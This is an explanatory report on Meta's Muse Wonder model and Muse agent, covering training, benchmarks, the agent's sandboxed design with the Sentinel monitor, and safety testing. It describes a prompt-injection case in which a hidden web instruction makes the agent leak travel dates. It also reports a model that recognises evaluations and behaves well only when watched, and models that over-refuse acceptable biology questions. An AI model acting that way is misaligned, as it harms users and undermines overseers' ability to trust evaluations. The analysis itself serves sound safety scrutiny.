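### What goes into the model and what comes out

Muse Wonder accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF documents but returns only text, according to *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a site that tracks model prices. The model can still write software and operate an agent's browser or email, because program code and the instructions for those tools are text. One demonstration in *Muse Wonder* (2026), the technical post Meta released with the model, is a playable 3D kitchen game that the model built from images.

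The model's context window, the most material it can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. That includes its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and its own output. *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the rounded figure of 1 million for both versions. Muse Spark 1.1 could already handle a million tokens in July, so Meta didn't gain a longer window from Watermelon's extra training.

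Muse Wonder Full, the more capable version, requires one of two Muse Code plans, Power or Maximum, according to The Rundown's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026). The Muse agent has separate paid plans with the same names. Meta describes the training of the two versions together, so it is unclear whether Full is a larger model, a longer-trained one, or the same model with more computing time per answer.

Meta has not disclosed the size of either version. Three days after the release, however, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reported that a different model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. The model uses only the active parameters for any one token, so it can store a great deal while doing relatively little arithmetic. Meta could not have kept these numbers secret, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can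 count its parameters.

Wang said Watermelon used about ten times Avocado's compute, but that isn't enough to work out Watermelon's size either. If Avocado also had 42 billion active parameters, which is only a guess, Watermelon could have anything from 42 billion to 420 billion, depending on how much more text Meta trained it on.

Developers pay $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder, which is 3.2 and 4.7 times the price of Muse Spark 1.3 ($1.25 and $4.25). This suggests that Muse Wonder is larger and costs more to run, but the price is weak evidence of size because Meta can charge what it likes for its best model.

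### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Meta trained both versions at Prometheus, a data centre it describes as "gigawatt-scale". A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The figure is for the whole site, so it doesn't show how much of it Meta used for Watermelon or for how long.

Meta says the release builds on the scaling approach it set out in April in *Introducing Muse Spark*, and extends that approach in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. These are different kinds of training, and a developer can spend more compute on either.

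In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of material and repeatedly predicts the next token. For each prediction it receives a penalty, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

penalty = −ln(probability of the correct token)

The penalty is about 2.3 if the model gave the correct token a 10% chance, and about 0.7 if it gave 50%. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty. To predict well across billions of pages, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Scaling pretraining means using more parameters, more training data or both.

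A pretrained model can continue a travel article but hasn't learned to book a flight. Reinforcement learning trains it to complete tasks like this. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and the training software makes the choices that led to good results more likely. In one common method, which Meta may or may not use, the model attempts the same task several times and the software compares each score with the average. For example, if success scores 1, failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The software makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

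Scaling this stage means more tasks, more attempts or longer tasks. Meta said it trained both versions on "diverse, long-running tasks", mainly in connection with coding. Long tasks matter for an agent because small error rates compound. If a job takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time but cannot fix mistakes, it finishes the job about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). At 99.5% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time.

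A model may also get better only at the kinds of task it practised. To test for this, Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that Meta had targeted in training and on tasks it had not. Meta reported that Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Muse Spark's trend would have predicted from Muse Wonder Full's score on the targeted ones. This is the right check, but Meta chose both sets of tasks.

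### Active Memory and Active Focus

Meta wanted Watermelon to have two abilities, which it calls Active Memory and Active Focus. Active Memory means carrying important facts about a user between conversations and retrieving them when relevant. Active Focus means continuing towards a difficult goal after setbacks by trying other approaches and adapting to new information.

A large context window doesn't provide the first of these. A model's parameters don't normally change when somebody talks to it, so it loses a fact from last month's conversation unless the surrounding software has saved it and puts it back into the model's input. That requires choosing what to save and when to retrieve it. Recognising when an old detail matters is harder than storing everything. For example, if a user mentioned in September that her father uses a wheelchair, a model with good Active Memory would look up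 that fact when she asks for a family hotel in November, even if she doesn't mention wheelchairs again.

The Muse agent could remember things before Watermelon. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, promised that the agent could act on details a person had mentioned only once, and that users could tell it to forget what it had learned. Active Memory therefore looks more like an attempt to improve an existing feature than a new one.

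Active Focus addresses the way errors add up over a long job. A model with a 2% error rate per step has about a 45% chance of finishing a 40-step job. If it corrects half of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 1% and the chance of finishing rises to about 67%. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) lists recovery from mistakes among the model's intended strengths.

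Under Meta's definition, the model should also stop to ask for clarification when it needs to and check in before important actions. The Rundown ran a small test of this by giving Muse Wonder a workshop to plan, then changing the requirements until the plan became impossible. The model passed by explaining the conflict and asking what could change. The test involved no tools, so it shows little about how the model behaves when it can act.

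The model should work around a sold-out hotel, but not around a refusal from the user or from the software that protects the user. It can treat both as failed steps, so training a model to keep trying makes it more important that something outside the model can stop it.

### The agent's private computer

Tarek Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described the agent's design on launch day in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Sheasha also confirms in a footnote that Hatch is Meta's internal name for the agent in its code. The footnote is better evidence than the Reuters report that the two names refer to the same agent.

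Each user gets a Linux virtual machine with its own browser, storage and processing power. The Associated Press reported that the machine holds both the agent and the user's data. The agent can write and run programs there, start subagents and schedule jobs for later. Users can also give it connectors, which link it to outside services such as email and Instagram, or to a car or home devices. Meta said it worked with the provider of each service it connected and wrote detailed instructions for the agent on how to use that service. If a service has no ready-made connector, the agent can sometimes write one.

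Sheasha divides the machine into two parts. The agent software, which engineers call the harness, runs in an isolated "cell" with the user's working files and the agent's tools. It can have full administrator rights, but only inside the cell. Passwords and the safety software are kept outside because the agent reads material from strangers. If a malicious web page takes control of the agent, the attacker should get the contents of the cell but not the passwords.

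A second agent, Sentinel, also runs outside the cell and controls what leaves it. When the Muse agent proposes an action, such as sending an email or submitting a form, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Axios reported that users can let the agent read from a service without letting it change anything, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. The agent doesn't ask about everything because Meta's executives worried that people would start approving requests without reading them.

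Sentinel can only be as good as its distinction between sensitive and routine actions. Suppose a user has allowed the agent to send email without asking, and a hidden instruction on a web page leads it to send the user's travel dates to a stranger. Sentinel would have to detect a problem with a kind of email the user had permitted. Separate safety models, which check the main model's inputs and outputs, might catch the hidden instruction first. Sheasha accepts that the agent "can and will still make mistakes" and presents the design as a way to limit the damage.

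### Arranging a trip, step by step

The main model runs outside the virtual machine, so the two communicate many times while arranging a trip. Suppose a user in Boston asks the agent to arrange a weekend in Chicago for her sister's birthday for less than $700. This example is invented, but the system components are those Meta has described.

1. The app on her phone sends the message to her virtual machine. The harness combines it with a list of available tools and any saved facts that seem relevant, such as her dislike of early flights.
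2. The harness sends this material to the computers that run the model. The safety models check the request and the reply. The reply is an instruction to look at her calendar.
3. The harness tries to use the calendar connector. Sentinel checks her permissions, finds that she has allowed the agent to read her calendar, and lets the request through. The harness sends the result back to the model.
4. The model's next instructions are to open an airline's website and enter the dates. The browser on the virtual machine does so, and she can watch. The contents of each new page go to the model, which returns the next click or piece of typing.
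5. The airline asks her to log in. The secure storage supplies her password without showing it to the agent.
6. Before the agent pays, it asks for her approval. Link, a payment service from the company Stripe, then creates a card number that works only once, so the airline's site never receives her real one.
7. The agent adds the flight to her calendar, if she has allowed that, and the purchase appears in a record of everything it has done. If a later step needs her approval, the agent contacts her again, even if she closed the app hours ago.

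The birthday dinner may be harder. Axios noted that the restaurant booking service Resy had said it would delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, a policy that a better model can't change.

In this example, the model works out which weekend is free, which flight suits her and which button to press. The virtual machine carries out the actions, so the model never contacts the airline itself. Sentinel and the user decide which actions may go ahead. This division of work let Meta switch from Anthropic's Claude models to its own during development.

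Her virtual machine is "private" in the sense that other users' agents can't get into it, but parts of her data leave it whenever the model has to read them. Sheasha says "limited data" goes out for inference (running the model) and telemetry (technical reports on how the system is working). Muse Confidential VM, the encrypted version that Meta promised for later in the year, will have to protect this data outside the virtual machine too, because encrypting only the virtual machine would leave the model's computers able to read whatever it sent them.

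### The agent on Muse Spark

According to Sheasha, Meta's staff had been building and using the agent since early 2026, months before the first leak about it. At launch, Meta said Muse Spark powered the agent and linked the model's name to its page on Muse Spark 1.3, the version it had released six days earlier.

One user's records mostly support this. In *Is Meta's Muse secretly running an OpenAI model?*, a post on a software company's blog, James (2026) examined the files in their own virtual machine, where the agent logs the model used in each session. Nearly every session used "Avocado". Since Meta said the agent ran on Muse Spark, this is further evidence, from the product itself, that Avocado was Muse Spark's internal name.

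The exception was a subagent that ran on September 21 on something labelled "azure/muse-special". Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and James found code nearby that referred to OpenAI's GPT models. An OpenAI model may have handled the session, but this isn't certain, because a label in a log can be out of date or misleading. The agent seems able to send different sessions to different models, which would make it harder to say exactly when it began to use a new one.

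The logged sessions contain no sign of Watermelon. In an October post, Meta said Muse Wonder would "soon power experiences" in the agent, starting with subscribers. The model would also handle work that needed more intelligence, such as generating "artifacts", meaning finished items like a small app or a document, and Meta would use it to develop specialised models for everyone who used the agent. Readers of Keverenge's headline that day could easily have concluded that the agent already had Muse Wonder, because the headline presented the model as the agent's way of keeping up with its rivals.

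Cost probably explains why paying users came first. If the Chicago trip takes 60 calls to the model, each with 20,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, it would cost about $5.16 with Muse Wonder and $1.58 with Muse Spark 1.3 at the prices Meta charges developers. Meta's own costs are presumably lower, and it can save money by reusing its processing of repeated input, for which it charges developers only $0.20 per million tokens. Even so, a model that costs three times as much per trip is hard to offer free to a very large number of people.

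### The November 6 update and what "trained with" means

On November 6 Meta carried out the last part of its October plan. In a post called *Bringing Specialized Models to Muse and Meta AI*, it announced new models for the agent and its general chat assistant, and said they were trained with Muse Wonder.

"Trained with" means that Muse Wonder helped make the new models, not that it answers when someone uses the agent. A large model can help train another by writing practice tasks, grading the other model's attempts, or producing good answers for it to imitate. The last method, called distillation, can give a small, cheap model some of the ability of a large one. For the trip to Chicago, Muse Wonder might work through thousands of simulated bookings, and a smaller model would then learn to produce the same steps.

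Meta had used distillation before. Hugging Face (2026), which hosts open models, described Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse. Distillation would suit the November models too, since Meta wanted models it could afford to offer to everyone. But "trained with" is a broader phrase that would be just as accurate if Muse Wonder had only graded the new models' work.

Sheasha wrote that Meta had trained the agent's model to use unfamiliar tools, follow instructions over long jobs, coordinate subagents and guard against prompt injection. A general model that scores well on law or coding may still need that training before it can safely manage someone's email, which is also a good reason to specialise.

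Meta claimed 2.4 times less forgetting and 67% better recovery for the update. These figures correspond closely to Active Memory and Active Focus, so they are Meta's most direct claims about what Watermelon did for the agent. Both are ratios, so the absolute improvements could be large or tiny. For example, forgetting would fall by a factor of 2.4 if the agent went from forgetting 24 of every 100 relevant details to forgetting 10, but also if it went from 2.4 to 1, which users would hardly notice.

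The recovery figure has the same problem. Take the 40-step job again, with a 2% chance of a mistake at each step, and assume that "recovery" means the share of mistakes the model repairs:

| Mistakes repaired before | Mistakes repaired after | Jobs finished before | Jobs finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 3% | 5% | 46% | 46% |

Both rows show a 67% improvement in recovery, but that means ten more finished jobs per hundred in the first row and less than one more in the second. Judging the update requires knowing the rates before and after, the tasks Meta used, and the model it used for comparison. The figures also come from Meta itself, and a memory test that a company designs for its own product may be easier than remembering what a real person said in passing two months ago.

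It is unclear whether Muse Wonder has reached the agent's paying users. In October, Meta promised it to them "soon" but gave no date, and The Rundown described that rollout as separate from the release to developers. The November update doesn't resolve this, because a subscriber could be using one of the specialised models without having had access to Muse Wonder.

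## How Watermelon performed in tests

Muse Wonder Full was close to the best model on the market when Meta released it on October 12. It scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that it tied with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

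Park (2026), who went through Meta's launch table row by row on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, reports that it gives these same figures for Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full. The agreement adds little evidence, because both accounts repeat a single measurement by Artificial Analysis. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 52.

### What the Intelligence Index measures

The current version of the index has nine evaluations, which Artificial Analysis groups into knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, according to Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of AI models. For example, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, which average to its total of 26.

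Models with the same total can therefore have quite different strengths. Le Recul's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 contre Muse Wonder Full* (2026) found that the two models, which both scored 56, had each won five of the ten evaluations that then made up the index.

The knowledge-work tests come closest to what Meta built Watermelon for. AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from a test by the software company Zapier, tests how well models automate business workflows. GDP.pdf tests how well they reason about long documents, using 4,592 pages of them. A model that does well on these tests has some of the skills a personal agent needs, but the tests don't show whether it would book the right hotel for a particular family.

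After the row over Llama 4's benchmarks, it matters whether a developer could have prepared a model for the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index in September partly to prevent such preparation, giving more weight to private questions that developers can't see. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science exam on which the best models had run out of room to improve. The next update replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which also has private questions. Muse Wonder Full's score of 56 is therefore better evidence of ability than a similar score on public questions.

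These changes also mean that scores from different months can be compared fairly only if they come from the same version of an index. The ordinary Muse Wonder's score fell from 52 in October to 44 in November only because Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of the index. A version change also seems to explain a drop for Muse Ember, a cheap model that Meta released in November. It first scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index, but a month later it was listed at 40 under version 2.1.

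### SWE-Marathon and the software around the model

SWE-Marathon, from the company Abundant AI, tests whether a coding agent can finish a large project without losing track of the task. ZenML's *Project-Scale Autonomous Coding Agent Benchmarking with Multi-Hour Trajectories* (2026) describes 20 tasks, such as building a complete application, rewriting existing code or writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). An agent may work for hours and use a billion tokens. The graders run tests the agent has never seen and compare its program with a reference version. They also have another agent use the program as a person would, and check for cheating.

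Meta reported 57.5% for Muse Wonder Full and 46.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. With 20 tasks, that 11.2-point lead is equivalent to about two tasks. Meta warns in its model card that this was not a controlled comparison with the same software setup for both models.

The warning matters because a score on a test like this depends on both the model and its harness, the agent software that decides which files the model receives, how it runs its code and what happens when the context window fills up. Suppose one harness writes a careful summary at that point and another discards the oldest material. With the second, a requirement from the first hour might be missing from the model's context by the sixth, causing the project to fail, and someone who saw only the scores would blame the model.

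Abundant AI could separate the two effects by running each model in each harness, which takes four sets of runs. If Muse Wonder Full won in both harnesses, its advantage would come from the model. Testing both models in one neutral harness would take half as many runs but be less convincing, because that harness might suit one model better. Meta's models may depend on their harness more than most, since the company had trained Muse Spark 1.2 specifically to work inside Muse Code.

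SWE-Marathon's official leaderboard shows a much smaller gap. Park found Muse Wonder Full in first place with 53.1%, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 51.3%. That lead equals about a third of one project. Muse Wonder Full's score differs by 4.4 points between Meta's results and the leaderboard, so a different setup or luck could easily reverse the order. Muse Wonder Full can reasonably be called one of the best models at long coding projects, but the 11-point lead is not a reliable measure of its advantage.

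A month earlier, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) had made a similar complaint about Muse Spark 1.3. The published scores made the model look like the best for coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Marie didn't think the comparison was that simple, because companies were publishing such scores with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools used. Meta's warning about SWE-Marathon was more informative, though anyone who looked only at the launch chart would have missed it.

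### Meta's table and its in-house tests

Meta compiled the launch table, which compares the two versions of Muse Wonder with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Its 14 rows cover nine tests of personal and workplace agents, four of coding, and the Intelligence Index. By Park's count, one of Meta's models came first in seven rows and Opus 5.5 in six. Meta repeatedly called its results "state-of-the-art", which is true of those seven rows.

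Muse Wonder Full took most of those first places. The ordinary Muse Wonder beat all three competitors in only four rows. Developers building products on Meta's model can use only this weaker version, because Full is limited to Muse Code subscribers, who pay $50 or $200 a month.

Meta wrote some of the tests itself, including MemoryBench for Active Memory, FocusBench for Active Focus and the Personal Superintelligence Index. A company that wants its model to remember what users tell it has good reason to write a memory test, especially if no suitable public one exists. But its tasks will naturally match its own idea of memory, which also guided the model's training. A competitor's model might remember equally well in some way the test doesn't reward.

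Meta also ran its competitors' models itself, and it acknowledges limits on those runs. Its engineers know which settings get the best results from Muse Wonder but are less likely to know this for Claude, so even an honest comparison can make a competitor's model look worse than it is.

MemoryBench shows how much depends on details. These are the scores, as relayed by The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), a machine-written article:

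| Model | MemoryBench score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 85.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.0 |

The article points out that Meta's description of the test doesn't give the number of questions. Without it, nobody can tell whether a lead of 4.1 points over Opus 5.5 is more than luck. If every question is simply right or wrong, the typical chance error in the gap between two models is roughly:

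error ≈ √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions. With 100 questions the error is about 5.2 points, so a gap of 4.1 points would mean very little. With 2,000 questions the error is about 1.2 points, and the same gap would almost certainly be real. The formula slightly overstates the error, because both models answer the same questions and some of the random variation cancels out.

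Muse Wonder Full did no better on MemoryBench than the ordinary Muse Wonder, which Meta had promised to users of the Muse agent. This suggests that those users would lose none of the memory ability that MemoryBench measures by not getting Full. Neither score is comparable with the reduction in forgetting that Meta claimed in November, which concerned different models.

Active Focus is harder to measure because it also includes checking with the user at the right times. A test that counted only finished tasks would reward a model for never checking. To measure what Meta describes, FocusBench would need some tasks in which the model should stop and check, and it would have to penalise a model that finished them anyway.

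Some of the other tests in Meta's evaluation were written outside the company. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, wrote the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model reads source documents and follows detailed instructions to produce legal work. Meta had no say in the tasks or the marking on tests like this one, which removes at least one way for a developer to favour its own model.

### The comparison with unfamiliar tasks

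Meta wanted to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks compared with targeted ones. People in the industry discuss this informally, complaining of "benchmaxxing" when a developer seems to have tuned a model for popular tests and praising "big model smell" when a model copes well with requests that nobody planned for. Models with similar test scores can still differ in how well they handle such requests.

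Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much work a model does before it answers. For each level, it plotted the model's average score on tasks Meta had not targeted against its score on tasks like those Meta focused on in the later stages of training. Both models improved on the untargeted tasks at a similar rate as reasoning effort increased. The points for Muse Wonder Full lay above the line formed by those for Muse Spark, which means it did better on untargeted tasks relative to its score on the targeted ones.

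Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose Muse Spark scores 50, 60 and 70 on the targeted tasks at three levels of effort, and 40, 45 and 50 on the unfamiliar ones. Its trend is then:

unfamiliar score = 15 + 0.5 × targeted score

If Muse Wonder Full scored 76 on the targeted tasks, the trend would predict 53 on the unfamiliar ones, so a score of 58 would be five points better than expected. Meta claims this kind of gain, though its real figures are different.

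If the result is sound, Watermelon's extra training made it more capable in general as well as better at the tasks it had practised. That would matter a lot for the Muse agent, because its users will ask for errands that engineers didn't simulate. It would also be a reason to expect the smaller models that Meta trains with Muse Wonder to do well, though they would need separate testing.

The result could have other explanations. Some of the targeted tasks may be broken or nearly impossible, so that no model can score much above 80. A far better model would then improve its score on them only slightly, while its score on the unfamiliar tasks could still rise freely. Its results would lie above the old trend even if it had improved equally at both. Alternatively, if Meta had tuned Muse Spark 1.3 unusually hard for the targeted tasks, that model's line would be low, and almost any less specialised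 model would land above it.

"Unfamiliar" is also an imprecise term. Meta uses it to mean tasks it didn't target in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The enormous body of text used in pretraining could still have included very similar material. A task can also closely resemble one that Meta did target. For example, filling in a visa application is not very new to a model trained to fill in insurance claims.

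To check the claim, an outsider would need both lists of tasks and would need to know whether Meta sorted them before or after seeing the scores. Scores for individual tasks would also help, because an average can hide one large gain among many small losses. This can happen even in independent testing. Artificial Analysis found that one evaluation made the largest contribution to Muse Spark 1.3's index gain over its predecessor.

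The outsider would then have to run the models, which Meta has made difficult. According to Meta's documentation, setting Muse Wonder to maximum effort in the API does not select Muse Wonder Full. The outsider would have to test Full through a Muse Code subscription, and would again face the problem of separating the model's performance from that of its harness.

Both models on the chart are Meta's, so even a successful check wouldn't provide the comparison most people want, which is with competitors' models. A competitor's model might be even higher on the chart. For now, the best available substitute is the private questions in the Intelligence Index. On that index, Muse Wonder Full did about as well as Sonnet 5.5 and slightly worse than Opus 5.5.

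### What developers and reviewers thought

Reviewers mostly accepted the scores but objected to the terms on which Meta was selling the models. In *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), the French trade publication LeMagIT wrote that the two models were competitive, matching Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on paper but not overtaking Opus 5.5. The reviewer thought the models' pricing and Meta's weak support for businesses held them back.

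Le Recul compared Muse Wonder Full with Sonnet 5.5 using independent measurements, early trials and nearly a thousand user comments. It concluded that the two models were nothing alike in practice, despite identical scores. Comments are a biased sample, since people with strong opinions write most of them, but they cover everyday work that tests leave out. Le Recul also noted that Sonnet 5.5 started at $20 a month and Muse Wonder Full at $50.

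Park warned that Muse Code subscriptions start in a "contributor mode", in which Meta gives subscribers more usage and trains future models on their code and conversations. They can turn this off. Meta isn't allowed to train on what developers send to Muse Wonder through the API, but that may not satisfy a company that wants no record kept. When The Stochastic Parrot tried to test Muse Wonder through a service set to use only providers that retain no data, the service refused the request.

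The site had prepared a 24-question memory test. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models each answered every question correctly, so the test was too easy to rank them and would probably have been too easy to rank Muse Wonder.

### GPT-5.5 and the current ranking

In July, Wang told staff that Watermelon had caught up with GPT-5.5. By October, Meta had very probably surpassed that level. Muse Wonder Full scored three points higher on the Intelligence Index than GPT-6 Astra, a later and more advanced OpenAI flagship than GPT-5.5.

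This doesn't prove that Wang was right in July, because Meta had three more months to improve the model, but his claim was at least plausible. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-5.5 at about 76 on its Coding Agent Index and Muse Spark 1.1, a much smaller model than Watermelon, at 69. The two ran in different harnesses, so the gap is only a rough guide, but ten times the compute might well have closed it.

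But OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol already led the same coding index with 80. By the time developers could use Watermelon, Opus 5.5 was ahead of it on the Intelligence Index, and newer models soon followed. On November 17 Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so Muse Wonder Full had lost its tie for second place within about five weeks.

How far Muse Wonder Full has fallen is hard to say, because its 56 comes from the old version of the index. The ordinary Muse Wonder still scored 44 on the new version on December 8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). These are the closest models in that comparison:

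| Model and reasoning effort | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder, maximum | 44 | $6.95 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, low | 41 | $0.18 |
| Muse Ember 1.1, maximum | 41 | $0.08 |

GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two November models, came within three points of Muse Wonder when Sol ran at low effort and Muse Wonder at maximum, for about a fortieth of the cost. Meta's own Muse Ember 1.1 is cheaper still, and it did slightly better than Muse Wonder as a coding agent, scoring 46 against 44 when both ran in Muse Code. Muse Ember 1.1 cost $0.08 per coding task, compared with $7.59 for Muse Wonder.

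Meta's prices can explain nearly all of this. Muse Wonder costs 57 times as much per token as Muse Ember 1.1 for ordinary input or output, and 100 times as much for cached (repeated) input. An agent resends the same material to the model at almost every step, so cached input can make up a large part of the bill.

The cheaper model, Muse Ember 1.1, can't replace Muse Wonder for every task. It answered only 25% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the lowest share among the similarly capable models that Artificial Analysis compared. But on AutomationBench-AA, the business test closest to an agent's daily work, even the first Muse Ember matched Muse Wonder's 68.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

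## Safety tests of the model and problems reported by users of the agent

Before the October release, Meta concluded that Muse Wonder Full, without safeguards, might give serious help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Meta released the model because it judged that the safeguards reduced this risk enough. People have reported different problems with the Muse agent, such as the agent reading private messages without the owner's knowledge. So far, nothing has linked these problems to Watermelon.

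### How Meta decides whether a model is safe to release

Meta bases these decisions on its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and people losing control of an AI system. For each one, Meta estimates how much a model adds to the risk of a catastrophe. The relevant levels are "high" and "moderate or lower". Under Meta's previous framework, from February 2025, the risk was high if a model would bring someone significantly closer to a catastrophic attack without enabling it. The current definition may differ in its details.

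Meta tested Muse Spark first without safeguards and then with them. The first round shows what the model could do for someone who got past every protection, and the second shows how much of that ability an ordinary user can reach. Meta can release the model if the remaining risk is moderate or lower in all three areas. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives meeting this standard as Meta's reason for releasing the July update.

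For Muse Spark, Meta layered its safeguards by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and adding guardrails to the surrounding system. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and a separate filter catches 95% of the dangerous answers it does give. If the two fail independently, only 0.25% of dangerous requests succeed (0.05 × 0.05). But someone who tries 100 different wordings still has about a 22% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰). The layers may also fail together, because a request disguised as a school exercise can get past both. The final rating therefore depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to break the safeguards.

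### The model card for Muse Wonder

Meta's model card, published in October, covers all three dangers. According to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026), Meta could not rule out that the model reached the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in every area.

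"Could not rule out" is a sensibly cautious standard, under which Meta treats an uncertain case as if the danger were real. A model that fails basic questions about laboratory work is clearly below the threshold, but one that answers them all correctly may or may not be above it, because answering questions is easier than guiding a real person through an experiment that keeps going wrong.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* had earlier assessed Muse Spark, a weaker model, as "likely reaching" the high-risk category for chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta's wording in October was milder, but Muse Wonder Full is unlikely to be less able to help with biology than Muse Spark, so the change probably doesn't mean that the danger had fallen.

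The rating with safeguards describes the system as Meta tested it, and safeguards can change after a release. The nonprofit SecureBio tracks such changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists. Some of the prompts are dangerous enough that a model should refuse them for general users, and others are harmless or close to the boundary, so a model should answer them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives three examples from other developers' models:

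| Model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dangerous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Dangerous prompts refused | 88.5% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Acceptable prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

The change in Opus 5.5 took one week. Throughout that week the model refused about 99% of the dangerous prompts, so a test of refusals alone would not have shown that it was also refusing most of the acceptable ones. Meta's statement that Muse Spark showed "state-of-the-art refusal" in chemistry and biology calls for the same caution, because a model can score well on refusals partly by refusing acceptable questions from biology students.

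Meta can adjust Muse Wonder's guardrails after release because it runs the model itself. If it published the weights, anyone could run the model without the guardrails and could probably train away many of the refusals. Meta has not decided whether to publish them. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this decision also determines how Meta files in Europe.

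### Cyber misuse, privacy and control

Misuse is harder to prevent with refusals in cybersecurity than in biology. Meta wants Muse Wonder to help defenders find flaws in code and to refuse to help with attacks. But someone who wants to fix a flaw may send the same code and ask the same question as someone who wants to exploit it. Meta published results on a Cyber Misuse Refusal Benchmark, which can show how the model handles openly malicious requests but is weaker evidence of how it handles an attacker who splits the work into requests that each look innocent.

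Meta trained the model not to share private information without permission, but that doesn't show how well the training worked. Privacy is also difficult to test with single requests, because whether information is private depends on who receives it. For example, an agent should give a user's home address to a delivery company, but usually not to a stranger who asks for it in a message.

Loss of control includes a model evading the people who supervise it or taking actions they can't reverse. Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1's capabilities in this area were themselves within the "moderate or lower" threshold, whereas the rating Pogorelec relays for Muse Wonder takes protections into account. Meta also recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action, and it acknowledges errors in multi-step reasoning in the card.

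Meta nevertheless called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date". This compares Muse Wonder only with Meta's earlier models, not with Claude or GPT-6. The claim also needs supporting figures, such as how often each model deceived a user or acted without permission.

As of early December, eight weeks after the release, Meta doesn't seem to have published the fuller safety report it had promised. Its evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 has the same date as that model's release in July. Outsiders therefore have less safety information about Meta's most capable model than they had about an update to a weaker one. Until Meta publishes the results, "most aligned" is best treated as the company's own opinion.

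### Why the earlier Muse Spark tests still matter

The Muse Spark reports show what kind of evidence Meta could provide. They cover dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Meta reported low rates of deception. Meta tested the model again when it introduced a mode that did more work on each question, and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded in June that the existing safeguards were still adequate in that mode. A similar check would be useful for Muse Wonder Full, because more computing time per answer can make the same model more capable.

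Muse Spark's low rates of deception are harder to interpret because, as Apollo Research found, the model often recognised tests. It frequently labelled a scenario an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because somebody was evaluating it. In the extreme case, where a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, the effect is:

measured rate of bad behaviour = (1 − share of tests recognised) × real rate

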